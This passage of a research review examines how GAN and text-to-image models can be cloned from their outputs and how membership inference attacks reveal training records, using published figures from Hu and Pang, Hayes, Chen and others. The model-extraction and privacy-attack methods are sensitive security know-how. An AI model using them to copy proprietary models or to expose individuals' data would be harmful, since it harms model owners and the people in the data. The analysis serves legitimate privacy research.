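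One pair can be enough because in many of these models each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels. Spingarn and Michaeli slightly changed the central pixel of an image and recorded how far the effect spread in the output. For several noise-removal models, the effect stayed within a square of about 50 by 50 pixels. Every such square in the pair serves as a separate training example, and an image of 512 by 512 pixels contains more than 200,000 overlapping ones.

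This method works less well when the model has to behave differently from one image to the next. Spingarn and Michaeli copied a noise-removal model called Restormer from one example of 320 by 480 pixels. The copy reached a PSNR of 37.01 when every image had the same level of noise, but only 30.08 when the level varied, because one example shows only one level. The method can't be used on a GAN that starts from a latent code, because the code isn't an image and can't be cut into squares that match squares of the output.

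### From GANs to text-to-image services

Hu and Pang copied GANs designed in 2018 and 2019, and most of their experiments used thumbnail-sized images. As of 2026, commercial services mostly run diffusion models that generate images from written prompts, and recent research on copying image generators has largely shifted to those models.

In newer attacks, the attacker still trains on the target's outputs but now collects each image with its prompt. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with no limit on queries, because a copy of a leading model would be very valuable. In *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker starts from a public pretrained model and fine-tunes it on the collected images. The paper tests a narrow form of copying, in which the new model picks up the style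 of particular painters.

People also do this openly. *ShareGPT-4o-Image* (2025) presents a public dataset of 91,000 images made with OpenAI's GPT-4o, about as many as in Hu and Pang's largest collection. The researchers further trained Janus-Pro, an open model, on this dataset. The resulting model generated better images from text than the original and could also edit existing images.

These results confirm that a model's outputs can pass on much of its ability, even for systems far larger than the GANs of 2021. They are weaker evidence of how much can be learned from the outputs alone, because a pretrained model can already make good images before it is trained on any of the target's. Hu and Pang's clones learned to generate faces and churches entirely from the target generators' samples. However, their figures of 50,000 images and a distance of about 1 come from small pictures of one kind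 of subject, and do not show what copying a modern text-to-image service would take.

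## Why is the copy farther from the training data than the original, and what narrows the gap?

In all eight experiments with 50,000 samples, the clone was farther from the training data than its target was. Hu and Pang attribute this to the target's imperfection. In practice, training leaves the target's distribution, p_g, different from the training data's distribution, p_r, and the clone learns only from p_g. If the target makes too few faces with glasses, the clone will tend to make too few as well.

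The clones are farther from the training data than the target is because they have errors of their own in addition to those they copy from the target. A perfect clone would be exactly as far from the training data as the target.

### How the two errors combine

Because the square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, the target's errors and the clone's own errors together limit how far the clone can be from the training data:

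√FID(p̃_g, p_r) ≤ √FID(p̃_g, p_g) + √FID(p_g, p_r)

Squaring the right-hand side gives an upper bound on the clone's distance to the training data. Hu and Pang don't calculate this bound, but it follows from their published figures. When a PGGAN copied the PGGAN face generator, the bound was (√1.02 + √3.40)² ≈ 8.1, and the measured distance was 4.93. When an SNGAN copied the SNGAN church generator, the bound was (√8.76 + √12.72)² ≈ 42.6, and the measured distance was 30.04. The other six clones were also well below their bounds.

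A clone would reach the ceiling only if its errors moved the features in the same direction as the target's errors. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the two FIDs would roughly add, like the squares of the perpendicular sides in Pythagoras' theorem, giving 4.42 for the faces and 21.48 for the churches. The measured FID exceeds the sum for both of these clones and for five of the other six, so the clones' errors seem to go partly in the same direction as their targets'.

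The excess was largest when an SNGAN copied an SNGAN. Only the PGGAN that copied the SNGAN church generator came in below the simple sum, at 14.56 against a sum of 14.93. Perhaps an SNGAN trained on another SNGAN's output reproduces the errors typical of that design, while a PGGAN introduces different ones. This explanation is tentative because there is only one figure per pairing.

The inequality holds even though image features are not Gaussian, because FID compares only the Gaussians fitted to them. Estimation error is a bigger concern. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that the usual estimate has a bias that can grow with the square of the number of features and shrinks only in proportion to the number of images. Chong and Forsyth (2019) show in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that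 the bias also differs from one generator to another, so it doesn't cancel out in comparisons. Estimation error alone could explain an excess as small as 4.93 over 4.42, but it is less likely to explain 30.04 over 21.48.

A newer method could test the idea directly. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) splits an FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. When it compared images from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, with real photographs, one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of the distance. That direction ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, and the generated images were too far towards the simple end. The same analysis of a clone would show whether it goes further than its target in the directions where the target already errs.

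### What more samples can and cannot fix

Collecting more samples reduces the clone's own errors. When a PGGAN was used to clone a PGGAN face generator, the clone's distance to the training data fell from 4.93 with 50,000 samples to 4.65 with 70,000 and 4.44 with 90,000. The target's distance is 3.40, which Hu and Pang treat as the ideal for a clone.

They conclude that the distance reaches a plateau. The figures support this only weakly, because the last 20,000 samples still reduced the distance by 0.21, compared with 0.28 for the 20,000 before them. For the SNGAN clone of the same target, the distance fell without slowing, from 9.29 to 8.38 and then to 7.38.

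The last of those figures is lower than the 7.60 of an SNGAN trained on all 202,599 real faces. The SNGAN trained on 90,000 generated faces therefore ended closer to the real photographs than the one trained on the photographs themselves, though the difference is small and may be due to chance.

Theory supports a plateau better than the measurements do. With unlimited samples and perfect training, the clone's distribution would match p_g exactly, so its distance to the training data would equal the target's, 3.40. Samples from p_g don't show where p_g differs from the training data, so the clone could get closer than that only by luck.

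### Rare kinds of image become rarer

The comparison of 30 groups of images shows where the errors fall. Hu and Pang found that the target tends to make too many images of the kinds that are common in the training data and too few of the rare kinds. The clone then exaggerates both tendencies. The divergences between the group profiles, for the face generators, are as follows (all multiplied by 1,000):

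| Target | Clone | Target to training data | Clone to target | Clone to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | PGGAN | 4.14 | 1.83 | 9.10 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | 4.14 | 5.88 | 15.95 |
| SNGAN | PGGAN | 16.36 | 1.60 | 18.56 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | 16.36 | 8.90 | 34.12 |

For divergences this small, unrelated changes would again roughly add up. In every row, the clone's divergence from the training data is greater than the sum of the other two divergences (9.10 against 5.97 in the first row). So copying tends to shift the mix of images further in the same direction as the target did.

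Suppose, for example, that one kind of face accounts for 0.5% of CelebA, or about 1,000 photographs, but only 0.4% of the target's output. A clone trained on 50,000 of the target's samples then gets about 200 examples of that face, compared with the target's 1,000, and will probably produce it even less often than the target does.

Repeatedly training models on the outputs of earlier models can cause model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), performance on rare cases deteriorates early in this process. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that, in theory, variety inevitably collapses if generated data completely replace the real data in every generation. A clone trained only on samples is a single generation of this kind, so the theory suggests the direction of its error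 but not the size.

The loss of rare images matters for privacy because any unusual records the target has memorised may leave the fewest traces in its samples, and therefore in the clone.

### Adding some of the real training data

The most direct way to correct the target's errors is to obtain some of its training data. In Hu and Pang's preprint, the attacker trains the clone on 50,000 samples, then continues training with 10%, 20% or 30% of the real photographs added. The conference version omits this experiment.

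For CelebA, 10% is 20,259 photographs, so a clone with 10% of the real data trains on about as many images as one with 70,000 samples. The table compares the distances to the training data at roughly equal totals, with the PGGAN face generator as the target:

| Images in total | PGGAN clone, samples only | PGGAN clone, with real data | SNGAN clone, samples only | SNGAN clone, with real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
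| About 70,000 | 4.65 | 4.54 (10%) | 8.38 | 8.16 (10%) |
| About 90,000 | 4.44 | 4.15 (20%) | 7.38 | 7.02 (20%) |
| About 110,000 | – | 3.78 (30%) | – | 6.59 (30%) |

Real photographs helped more than the same number of extra samples. With 10% of the real data, the advantage was only 0.11 for the PGGAN clone and 0.22 for the SNGAN clone, but it was larger with 20%. With 30%, the PGGAN clone's distance was within 0.38 of its target's distance of 3.40.

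The effect was much greater for the worst face clone, the SNGAN clone of an SNGAN. Its distance fell from 17.32 to 11.04 with 10% of the real data and to 7.89 with 30%, close to the target's own 7.60. This clone fits Hu and Pang's statement that the first 10% helps most and that the benefit then flattens out, but the PGGAN clone of the PGGAN improved by almost the same amount at each step (0.39, 0.39 and 0.37).

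Hu and Pang don't compare these clones with a GAN trained on the real photographs alone. An attacker with 30% of CelebA has more than 60,000 real faces, more than the number of samples taken from the target, and might do nearly as well without the target at all. The figures show that real data improve a clone, but not how much the stolen samples contribute once the attacker has that many photographs.

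Theory gives some reason to expect even a small share of real data to help. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies a Gaussian that is re-estimated repeatedly, each time from a mixture of real data and samples from the previous estimate. Any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse in the long run, though the estimate of the mean converges more slowly as the share approaches zero. An attacker, by contrast, copies the GAN only once and has a fixed set of photographs, with no fresh supply of real data.

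### Selecting samples with the target's discriminator

An attacker who has the target's discriminator can use it to select better samples before training the clone. The discriminator may still hold useful information even though the generator has already learned from it. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons: the networks have limited capacity, training may stop early to save computation, and detecting that a distribution is wrong may be easier than producing the right one.

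The formula for the ideal discriminator shows how to extract that information. Rearranging it gives the density ratio:

r(x) = p_r(x) / p_g(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x))

A ratio of 4 means that the target makes such images a quarter as often as it should, and a ratio of ½ means that it makes them twice as often as it should. Images with a ratio of ½ should therefore appear half as often. Azadi and colleagues point out that discarding every image with a low ratio leaves too few images in the tails of the distribution.

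Azadi and colleagues use rejection sampling, which keeps each image with probability r(x)/M, where M is the highest value of r(x) for any image. But nobody can calculate M exactly, and if it is very large, the method rejects almost everything. In one test, 98.9% of the samples had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance until the researchers added an adjustment that makes the method less exact.

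Hu and Pang use a different method. *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* (Turner, Hung and colleagues, 2018) adapted it from a standard statistical algorithm. The method doesn't need M because it only compares images with one another.

The attacker first calibrates the discriminator's scores, because in Hu and Pang's PGGANs and SNGANs these aren't probabilities and can't be used directly in the density ratio. To do this, the attacker fits a logistic regression to the scores of some real training photographs (10% of the training set in these experiments) and an equal number of generated images. The regression converts a score into the probability c(x) that image x is real, and the density ratio is r(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

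The attacker next starts a chain at a real photograph, x, and draws a sample, x′, from the target. The chain moves to the new image with probability

p = min(1, r(x′)/r(x))

and otherwise stays where it is. Suppose the current image has a calibrated score of 0.8 and the new one has 0.6. Their density ratios are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the chain moves with probability 1.5/4 = 0.375. In the other direction it would always move. After a fixed number of draws, K, the attacker keeps the image that the chain has reached, or discards the result if the chain never left the real photograph. Each further image needs a new chain.

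To see why this works, suppose the current image follows p_r. The chain moves from x to x′ at the rate p_r(x) p_g(x′) min(1, r(x′)/r(x)). Since p_r(x) = r(x) p_g(x), this equals p_g(x) p_g(x′) min(r(x), r(x′)), which stays the same if x and x′ are swapped. Moves in the two directions therefore balance, so the next image also follows p_r. A chain that starts from a real photograph follows p_r from the beginning.

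All of this assumes accurate density ratios, and raw discriminators don't provide them. Turner and colleagues tested one with a statistic that should have stayed between about −3.35 and 3.35 throughout training. It ranged from −77.57 to 48.98 before calibration and from −2.91 to 3.60 afterwards. But they calibrated on held-out photographs, while Hu and Pang used photographs from the target's training set. A discriminator may score photographs higher if it has trained on them, which could distort the calibration.

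The method also can't add a kind of face that the target never produces, because it only selects from the target's samples. But it can double the share of a kind that the target produces half as often as it should. In a one-dimensional example, Turner and colleagues recovered most of a cluster that the generator had largely missed, but not its far edge, where the generator almost never produced a sample.

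Selection can be expensive too. Turner and colleagues often set K, the number of draws per selected image, to 640, so 50,000 selected images would require 32 million draws. At the Google price that Hu and Pang use, those draws would cost about $48,000, compared with $73.50 for 50,000 ordinary samples. Hu and Pang acknowledge that selection takes more queries, but they match the experiments by the number of images kept rather than the number drawn.

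A better discriminator makes the chain move less often. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the chain accepted more than 20% of new images when the discriminator's AUC for telling real images from generated ones was below 0.90, but only 10% when it was 0.95. In the extreme case, according to *Metropolis-Hastings view on variational inference and adversarial training* (2018), a discriminator overfitted to its training data might in principle select a perfect match to them, but the acceptance rate would be too low to be practical.

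### How much selection helps

Hu and Pang first demonstrate the method on points in a plane. The training data form a grid of 25 Gaussian clusters, and a generated point counts as good if it lies within four standard deviations of its cluster's centre. Selection raised the share of good points from 94.15% to 95.64%. This removed about a quarter of the bad points, but 99.97% of real points would pass this test. The percentage also doesn't show whether each cluster contained the right share of points, which matters more for the loss of rare groups.

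There is some evidence that selection improves real images as well. Azadi and colleagues used their own version to reduce the FID of a strong ImageNet generator from 14.79 to 13.57, about 8%. This improvement is in the selected images, before anyone trains a clone on them.

Hu and Pang report that training clones on selected samples reduced the clones' distance to the training data, most clearly when the target was an SNGAN. Their full attack also trains the clone on the 10% of real photographs used for calibration. It did better still, but the real photographs alone could explain that further improvement.

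The preprint allows a fairer comparison, because it also includes clones trained with real data but without selection. These are the divergences between each PGGAN clone's group profile and the training data's, again multiplied by 1,000:

| Training of the clone | Faces | Churches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 9.10 | 19.14 |
| Selected samples | 8.17 | 19.89 |
| Ordinary samples and real data | 8.21 | 16.95 |
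| Selected samples and real data | 7.53 | 18.65 |

For faces, selection helped both with and without real data. For churches, selection alone made the mix of images slightly worse (19.89 against 19.14), and the clone with real data did better without selection (16.95 against 18.65). By a rough calculation, chance differences in which 50,000 images each clone produces would typically shift such a comparison by about 0.6, so the first difference could be chance. The second probably isn't sampling error, but it could still reflect luck in training, since there is only one figure per setting.

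The third row of the table is the right comparison, because calibration requires the real photographs, and an attacker who has them can simply train on them. Hu and Pang report that adding selection generally brought the clone closer to the training data, as measured by FID, than real data alone did, though for churches the mix of images got worse.

Later research on model collapse hasn't settled how well selection works. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) used an entropy-based rule to choose 40,000 training images from a pool of about 53,000. The resulting model had a better FID than the baseline, but four fifths of the pool was real images. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) notes that nobody has yet thoroughly evaluated methods for filtering generated data.

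The attack also assumes an unusual attacker, who has the target's discriminator but must still query its generator. An attacker with both networks can generate samples without querying the target, but has little reason to train a clone, especially for membership inference, because they can use the target's own discriminator.

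## What does inside access to a GAN reveal about its training records?

Inside access can expose almost all of a GAN's training records or almost none, depending mainly on which network the attacker has and how many records the developer trained the GAN on. Attacks on the target itself are the benchmark for attacks that use a clone.

### Scoring records with the discriminator

Hayes and colleagues' attack needs only the discriminator, a pool of candidate records and the size of the training set, n. The attacker scores every candidate with the discriminator, ranks them by score and labels the top n as members. The scores needn't be probabilities, because only their order matters.

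The attack works because the discriminator trains on a fixed list of records, not on the whole distribution p_r. A discriminator with unlimited capacity, trained to completion on that list, would separate members from non-members perfectly. At each listed record, the training data would be far denser than the generated data, so the ideal score, p_r/(p_r + p_g), would be close to 1. Everywhere else there would be generated data but no training data, so the score would be 0, even for a genuine photograph that was not on the list. A real discriminator falls somewhere between this extreme and one that scores all realistic images alike.

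*Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (2021) shows examples of both outcomes, using discriminators trained to output +1 on real images and −1 on generated ones. One ended up outputting 0 for every image, including those it had trained on. Another memorised its training images and labelled unseen real images as fake. Small training sets make memorisation more likely. In *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021), a discriminator trained on 1,000 faces overfitted even though the researchers randomly altered the images during training to prevent it.

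Researchers often measure this overfitting as a gap between average scores, as *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) explains:

gap = E[φ(D(x_train))] − E[φ(D(x_test))]

Here φ is either the logarithm or the identity function. Because the gap is an average, it can be small even when a few records are strongly memorised.

Hayes and colleagues tested the attack on web photographs of faces (LFW), small pictures of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and retina scans. For faces and CIFAR-10, they trained each target on a random tenth of the dataset, or 1,323 and 6,000 images. They attacked DCGAN, an early convolutional design; a combination of DCGAN with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and reconstruct its training data; and BEGAN, whose discriminator is itself an autoencoder. The table gives the best top-n precision, the share of true members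 among the n records that the attack ranked highest:

| Target | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| DCGAN with VAE | 100% | 80% | – |
| BEGAN | 62% | 19% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Hayes and colleagues trained DCGAN with about half as many updates as its developers had used, after adjusting for the size of the training set, so unusually long training doesn't explain the DCGAN results.

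The retina result is harder to interpret because the discriminator may have partly separated diseased eyes from healthy ones. The training images all showed moderate to severe disease, and such images make up 19.7% of the dataset. Guessing would score 20%, so the non-members must have been almost entirely healthier eyes. Disease alone probably didn't make the task easy, though, because an attack through a clone barely beat guessing on the same images.

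BEGAN is considered resistant because of its results on CIFAR-10, where the attack did only 9 percentage points better than guessing. On faces, the attack still identified 62% of the training set's members. Hayes and colleagues nevertheless describe BEGAN as a model that generalises well, and they left it out of their later experiments.

### When the attacker has only a few records

Taking the n highest-scoring records works only if the attacker's pool contains the training set. An attacker with a single patient's scan needs to know what score is high enough to indicate membership. In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) learned this from shadow models, which are GANs that the attacker trains to imitate the target's training. They trained 20 on separate data, recorded how each discriminator scored its own members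 and non-members, and fitted a classifier to those scores. They call the attack black-box because it doesn't use the target's parameters, but it needs the target discriminator's scores.

The attack reached an AUC of 0.74 against an ordinary GAN trained on MNIST handwritten digits. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier flagged 88% of members but also 39% of non-members. If one candidate in ten were a member, only about a fifth of the flagged records would be members. The attack may be accurate enough to measure how much a model leaks, but a flag is poor evidence that any one person's record was in the training data.

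### A failed attack on music

The discriminator attack doesn't always succeed. Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, tried it on MuseGAN, which composes music for five instruments as a grid of notes. They trained one model on half of a dataset of 21,425 pieces and another on a tenth of the dataset for ten times as many rounds, hoping to make the second model overfit.

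The attack's top-n precision averaged 50.4% on the ordinary model and about 11% on the one meant to overfit. Chow and colleagues describe the second result as even worse, but the baselines differ. Guessing would have scored 49.7% on the ordinary model and 10.1% on the other, whose smaller training set supplied 2,639 of the 26,154 candidates. The attack was therefore close to guessing on both models. Its best result on the model meant to overfit, 13.4%, was slightly further above the baseline than its best result on the ordinary model.

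They also report an overall accuracy of about 82% for the second model and suggest that its discriminator may label too few pieces as members. But labeling 2,639 randomly chosen candidates as members would also give an accuracy of about 82%, because most of the candidates are non-members.

Chow and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. The music may be so repetitive that members and non-members look alike, or the models may not have overfitted much, since limited computing power restricted their training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that music itself resists membership inference. It does show that training for longer on less data doesn't guarantee that the discriminator will reveal which records it was trained on.

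### Searching the generator for a record

An attacker who has only the generator can measure how closely it can reproduce a record. The attack of Chen and colleagues assumes that a record is more likely to be a member if the generator is more likely to produce it. Nobody can calculate that probability directly, so they approximate it from k generated samples:

p_g(x) ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ exp(−L(x, G(zᵢ)))

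L measures the difference between the record x and a sample. Since the exponential shrinks quickly as L grows, the closest sample accounts for most of the sum. An attacker with the generator's parameters can therefore search for the latent code z whose output gives the smallest L:

L(x, G(z)) = λ₁‖x − G(z)‖² + λ₂L_lpips(x, G(z)) + λ₃(‖z‖² − dim(z))²

The first term compares the images pixel by pixel. L_lpips compares features from a pretrained network, which helps reproduce details that a pixel comparison would blur. The last term keeps the code realistic by penalizing it more as its squared length moves away from dim(z), the average for a standard Gaussian code of dim(z) numbers. For faces, Chen and colleagues set the three weights to 1, 0.2 and 0.001. For data other than images, they used only the first term.

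The attacker starts from a code, generates its image, and computes the gradient of the loss L, which shows how a small change in each number of the code would change L. The L-BFGS algorithm then updates the code in up to 1,000 steps. It uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the loss curves, which lets it choose better steps than it could from the current gradient alone. Because a search can get stuck at a poor code, the attacker runs it twice, once from the average code and once from the code of a generated image that already resembles the record. The attacker keeps the better reconstruction and calls the record a member if its loss is below a chosen threshold.

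Reconstruction error is useful evidence about membership only if the search can find a good code when one exists. Chen and colleagues tested the search on images that the generators had made themselves, for which a perfect code must exist. For all four face generators, it reproduced more than 99% of these images almost exactly. But when Webster and colleagues ran a similar search on a PGGAN trained on bedrooms, it reproduced none of the generator's own images. A large error from such a generator is weak evidence about membership, since the search may simply have failed.

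An attacker with access only to the latent code has no gradients to follow, so Chen and colleagues use Powell's method, which tries changes to the code and keeps those that reduce the loss. This takes much more computation than a search with gradients.

### Calibrating for easy and difficult records

Some images are easy for any generator to reproduce. A face against a plain wall may have a small error even if the target never trained on it, while a member with an elaborate hat may have a large one. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a reference generator, G_r, trained on similar data that doesn't include the target's training records. They search both generators for the record and subtract one error from the other:

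L_cal(x) = L(x, target's best reconstruction) − L(x, reference's best reconstruction)

Suppose the plain face is a non-member with an error of 2.0 on the target and 1.5 on the reference, and the face with the hat is a member with errors of 4.0 and 5.5. With a threshold of 3, the uncalibrated attack wrongly classifies the plain face as a member and the face with the hat as a non-member. Subtracting the reference error from the target error gives calibrated errors of 0.5 and −1.5, so a threshold of zero classifies both faces correctly.

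Chen and colleagues derive the subtraction from Bayes' rule. They assume that training is more likely to produce parameters θ that reconstruct the members well, with probability proportional to exp(−Σ L) over the members. Now compare the chance of obtaining the target's parameters, θ_v, if x was a member with the chance if it was not:

P(θ_v | member) / P(θ_v | non-member) = exp(−L(x; θ_v)) / E_θ′[exp(−L(x; θ′))]

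The denominator averages over the parameters θ′ that training might have produced without x. If one reference model can stand in for all of them, the ratio becomes exp(−L_cal). When half the candidates are members, the probability that x is a member is then 1/(1 + exp(L_cal)). In the example, this probability is 38% for the plain face and 82% for the face with the hat.

The derivation requires a reference model trained on all of the target's training records except x. An outsider doesn't have those records, so the attack uses a reference model trained on different data. The percentages therefore shouldn't be taken literally, though the subtraction can still improve the ranking.

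Calibration improved membership inference in most of the face experiments. With generator access, it raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.68 against PGGAN and from 0.63 to 0.76 against VAEGAN, which combines a GAN with a VAE. The AUC against DCGAN stayed at 0.55, although Chen and colleagues say calibration helped in every case.

### How much each level of access adds

Chen and colleagues compared all four levels of access on GANs trained on 20,000 CelebA faces. The targets included WGAN-GP, a GAN with a different loss function. The table gives the AUC of their calibrated attacks, and of Hayes and colleagues' attack for discriminator access. When the attacker has only samples, Chen and colleagues' attack uses the closest of 20,000 generated images instead of a search.

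| Access | PGGAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Latent-code | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Generator | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Discriminator | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

For the three ordinary GANs, leakage increases most by far between access to the generator and access to the discriminator. In VAEGAN, the generator leaks more than the discriminator. VAEGAN is trained explicitly to reconstruct its training images, and the generator attack measures how well it does this. It also had the worst FID of the four models, so poor image quality does not guarantee privacy.

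These results come from an easier version of the task, in which all of a person's photographs were either in the training set or out of it. The attack could then succeed partly by recognising the person rather than the particular photograph. Chen and colleagues also split individual photographs at random, which made the attacks weaker.

They state that generator access raised the AUC by at least 0.03 over sample-only access. Before calibration, this was true when they divided the data by person, with gains of 0.04 to 0.12. When they divided photographs at random, the gain was 0.11 for VAEGAN and 0.03 for PGGAN, but only 0.02 for WGAN-GP and 0.01 for DCGAN. Publishing an ordinary generator trained on 20,000 faces therefore added little risk for an individual photograph, at least from the uncalibrated attack.

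### Larger training sets hide individual records

The number of training records mattered more than access to the generator did. Chen and colleagues varied this number for faces, intensive-care patients' hospital records and the movements of Instagram users in New York. The next table gives the AUC without calibration, first for sample-only access and then for generator access. The targets are PGGAN for faces and WGAN-GP for the other data.

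| Training records | Faces | Medical records | Location traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.55 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.54 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 8,192 | – | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 / 0.55 | – | – |

With 512 training records, the samples alone revealed as much as the generator did. The generator's parameters helped most at intermediate sizes, such as 4,096 medical records, where they raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.67. With 8,192 records, neither the samples nor the generator revealed much.

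Chen and colleagues put the limits of the generator attack at 20,000 faces, 8,192 medical records and 2,048 location traces. The figure for faces is the largest number they tried. The figure for location traces applies only without calibration, since the calibrated attack still reached 0.67 with 4,096 traces and 0.57 with 10,000.

Webster and colleagues' reconstruction tests gave similar results. When they trained a generator directly to reconstruct its images, the median error was 97% lower on training images than on unseen ones with a training set of 128 images, 17% lower with 8,192 and 4% lower with 26,000. They also searched a PGGAN for matches to the eyes and mouth alone, in case it had memorised parts of faces, and found no significant difference between training and unseen images there either.

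Discriminators lose this information much more slowly as the training set grows. Hayes and colleagues report that their discriminator attack stayed near 100% at every training set size, partly because members made up more of the pool as the set grew, which also makes guessing more successful. AUC isn't affected by the share of members, and in Chen and colleagues' tests the discriminator attack still reached an AUC of 0.98 with 8,192 medical records and 0.93 with 10,000 location traces. How far the AUC drops depends on the GAN's design. For MedGAN, which was made for medical records, it fell from 1.00 with 64 records to 0.73 with 8,192.

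### Training an encoder instead of searching

The generator attack runs a separate search for every record. *An Auto-Encoder based Membership Inference Attack against Generative Adversarial Network* replaces these searches with an encoder that is trained once. The attacker samples 12,800 images from the published generator and trains the encoder to turn each image back into a latent code. The generator serves as the decoder, with its parameters frozen. Training reduces the squared difference between each image and the one the generator makes from the encoder's code.

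The attacker then passes the candidate records through the encoder and generator, and labels those with the smallest reconstruction errors as members. In the Isfahan tests, half the candidates were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

On GANs trained on 64 to 4,096 images, the auto-encoder attack was on average about 19% more accurate than Chen and colleagues' generator attack. The advantage was 20% on MNIST digits, 11% on pictures of clothing and 27% on CelebA faces. The auto-encoder attack was also faster when there were more than 512 candidates, because most of its computation goes into training the encoder.

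One possible reason the encoder beats a search for the best possible code is that it has learned only from generated images. A search can often find a fairly good match for an unfamiliar photograph, whereas the encoder may give it a poor code and so a larger error. If the generator's images are closer to the training records than to other records, this would widen the difference in error between members and non-members.

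The discriminator attack still did better in every comparison. The auto-encoder attack has the same weakness as the search. It did no better than guessing against a WGAN-GP trained on more than about 15,000 digits.

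## Can a copy stand in for the original in a white-box attack?

Outsiders almost never have access to a GAN's discriminator, so Hayes and colleagues tried scoring records with a clone's discriminator instead. In most of their tests, this identified training-set members more often than guessing would, but far less often than the target's own discriminator did. The reason it works is not obvious, because neither of the clone's networks trains on any real records.

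### Ranking records with the clone's discriminator

At each step of training the clone, the attacker collects 32 fresh samples from the target. The clone's discriminator learns to give these samples high scores and the clone's samples low ones, while the clone's generator learns to imitate the target. The attacker then ranks the candidates with this discriminator, as in the direct attack. The target doesn't have to be a GAN, and the attacker doesn't need to know its latent codes, because the attack uses only the target's samples.

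Hayes and colleagues used DCGAN for every clone. To keep training stable, they replaced the usual labels of 1 and 0 with random numbers, from 0.7 to 1.2 for the target's samples and from 0 to 0.3 for the clone's, and occasionally swapped the labels. The table compares the best top-n precision from each kind of discriminator:

| Target | Data | Target's own discriminator | Clone's discriminator | Guessing |
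|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Faces (LFW) | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| DCGAN with VAE | Faces (LFW) | 100% | 38% | 10% |
| DCGAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 37% | 10% |
| DCGAN with VAE | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| DCGAN | Retinas | 95% | 22% | 20% |

At 40% precision on faces, the attacker labels 1,323 photographs as members and is wrong about roughly 794 of them. That precision is four times what guessing would achieve, but the label is still poor evidence about any one photograph. On the retina scans, the only medical data, the attack barely worked.

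The clone attack's highest precision without outside information was 63%, against target models trained only on photographs of the ten people who appear most often in LFW. Those photographs make up 12.2% of the dataset, so random guessing would have a precision of about 12%. Hayes and colleagues expected such a uniform training set to cause more overfitting. But the non-members in this test were all photographs of other people, so a discriminator could have done well by recognising the ten faces, without memorising particular photographs.

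They also conclude that the attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture. On faces, attacks using DCGAN clones worked about equally well against both target designs. On CIFAR-10, the clone attack was 17 points worse against DCGAN with VAE than against DCGAN, but the direct attack was also 20 points worse, which suggests that this target leaked less to begin with. The evidence is thin because one target was a DCGAN and the other was built from one, so no clone was tested on a target with a really different design.

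### When the attacker already knows some members

In another version of the attack, the attacker knows 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members. The attacker trains the discriminator to give high scores to the known members and the target's samples, and low scores to the known non-members and the clone's samples. The known members and non-members are added only after 1,000 training steps, because adding them earlier produced a weaker discriminator. Top-n precision rose to 60% for faces, 58% for CIFAR-10 and 81% for retinas.

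These gains may be smaller than they look. Hayes and colleagues don't say whether the known members stayed in the pool that the attack ranked. If the known members did stay, an attacker could score 37% on faces or CIFAR-10 by listing them and guessing the rest. If the discriminator also put all of them in its top n, it found about 43% of the other members for faces and 40% for CIFAR-10, barely more than the 40% and 37% it found with no outside knowledge.

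The retina result has another weakness, because disease largely separated the members from the non-members. A discriminator trained on labelled examples of both could identify most members just by learning to recognise the disease, which entrants in a public competition had already trained software to do accurately. That would not be enough where non-members also had the disease, as is the case for a patient who wants to know whether a hospital used a particular scan.

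Knowing only members helped less consistently. With 20% of them known, precision rose from 40% to nearly 60% on faces but did not rise on CIFAR-10.

Hayes and colleagues also tested an attack without the clone's generator. They trained a plain classifier to separate the target's samples from known non-members, but it did no better than guessing. This is probably because the classifier could succeed in training by telling generated images from photographs, which doesn't help when every candidate is a photograph. A clone can't use this shortcut because both sets of its training images are generated. Adding known members to the classifier's training data raised its accuracy to 50% on faces and 33% on CIFAR-10.

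### Larger training sets and the cost of samples

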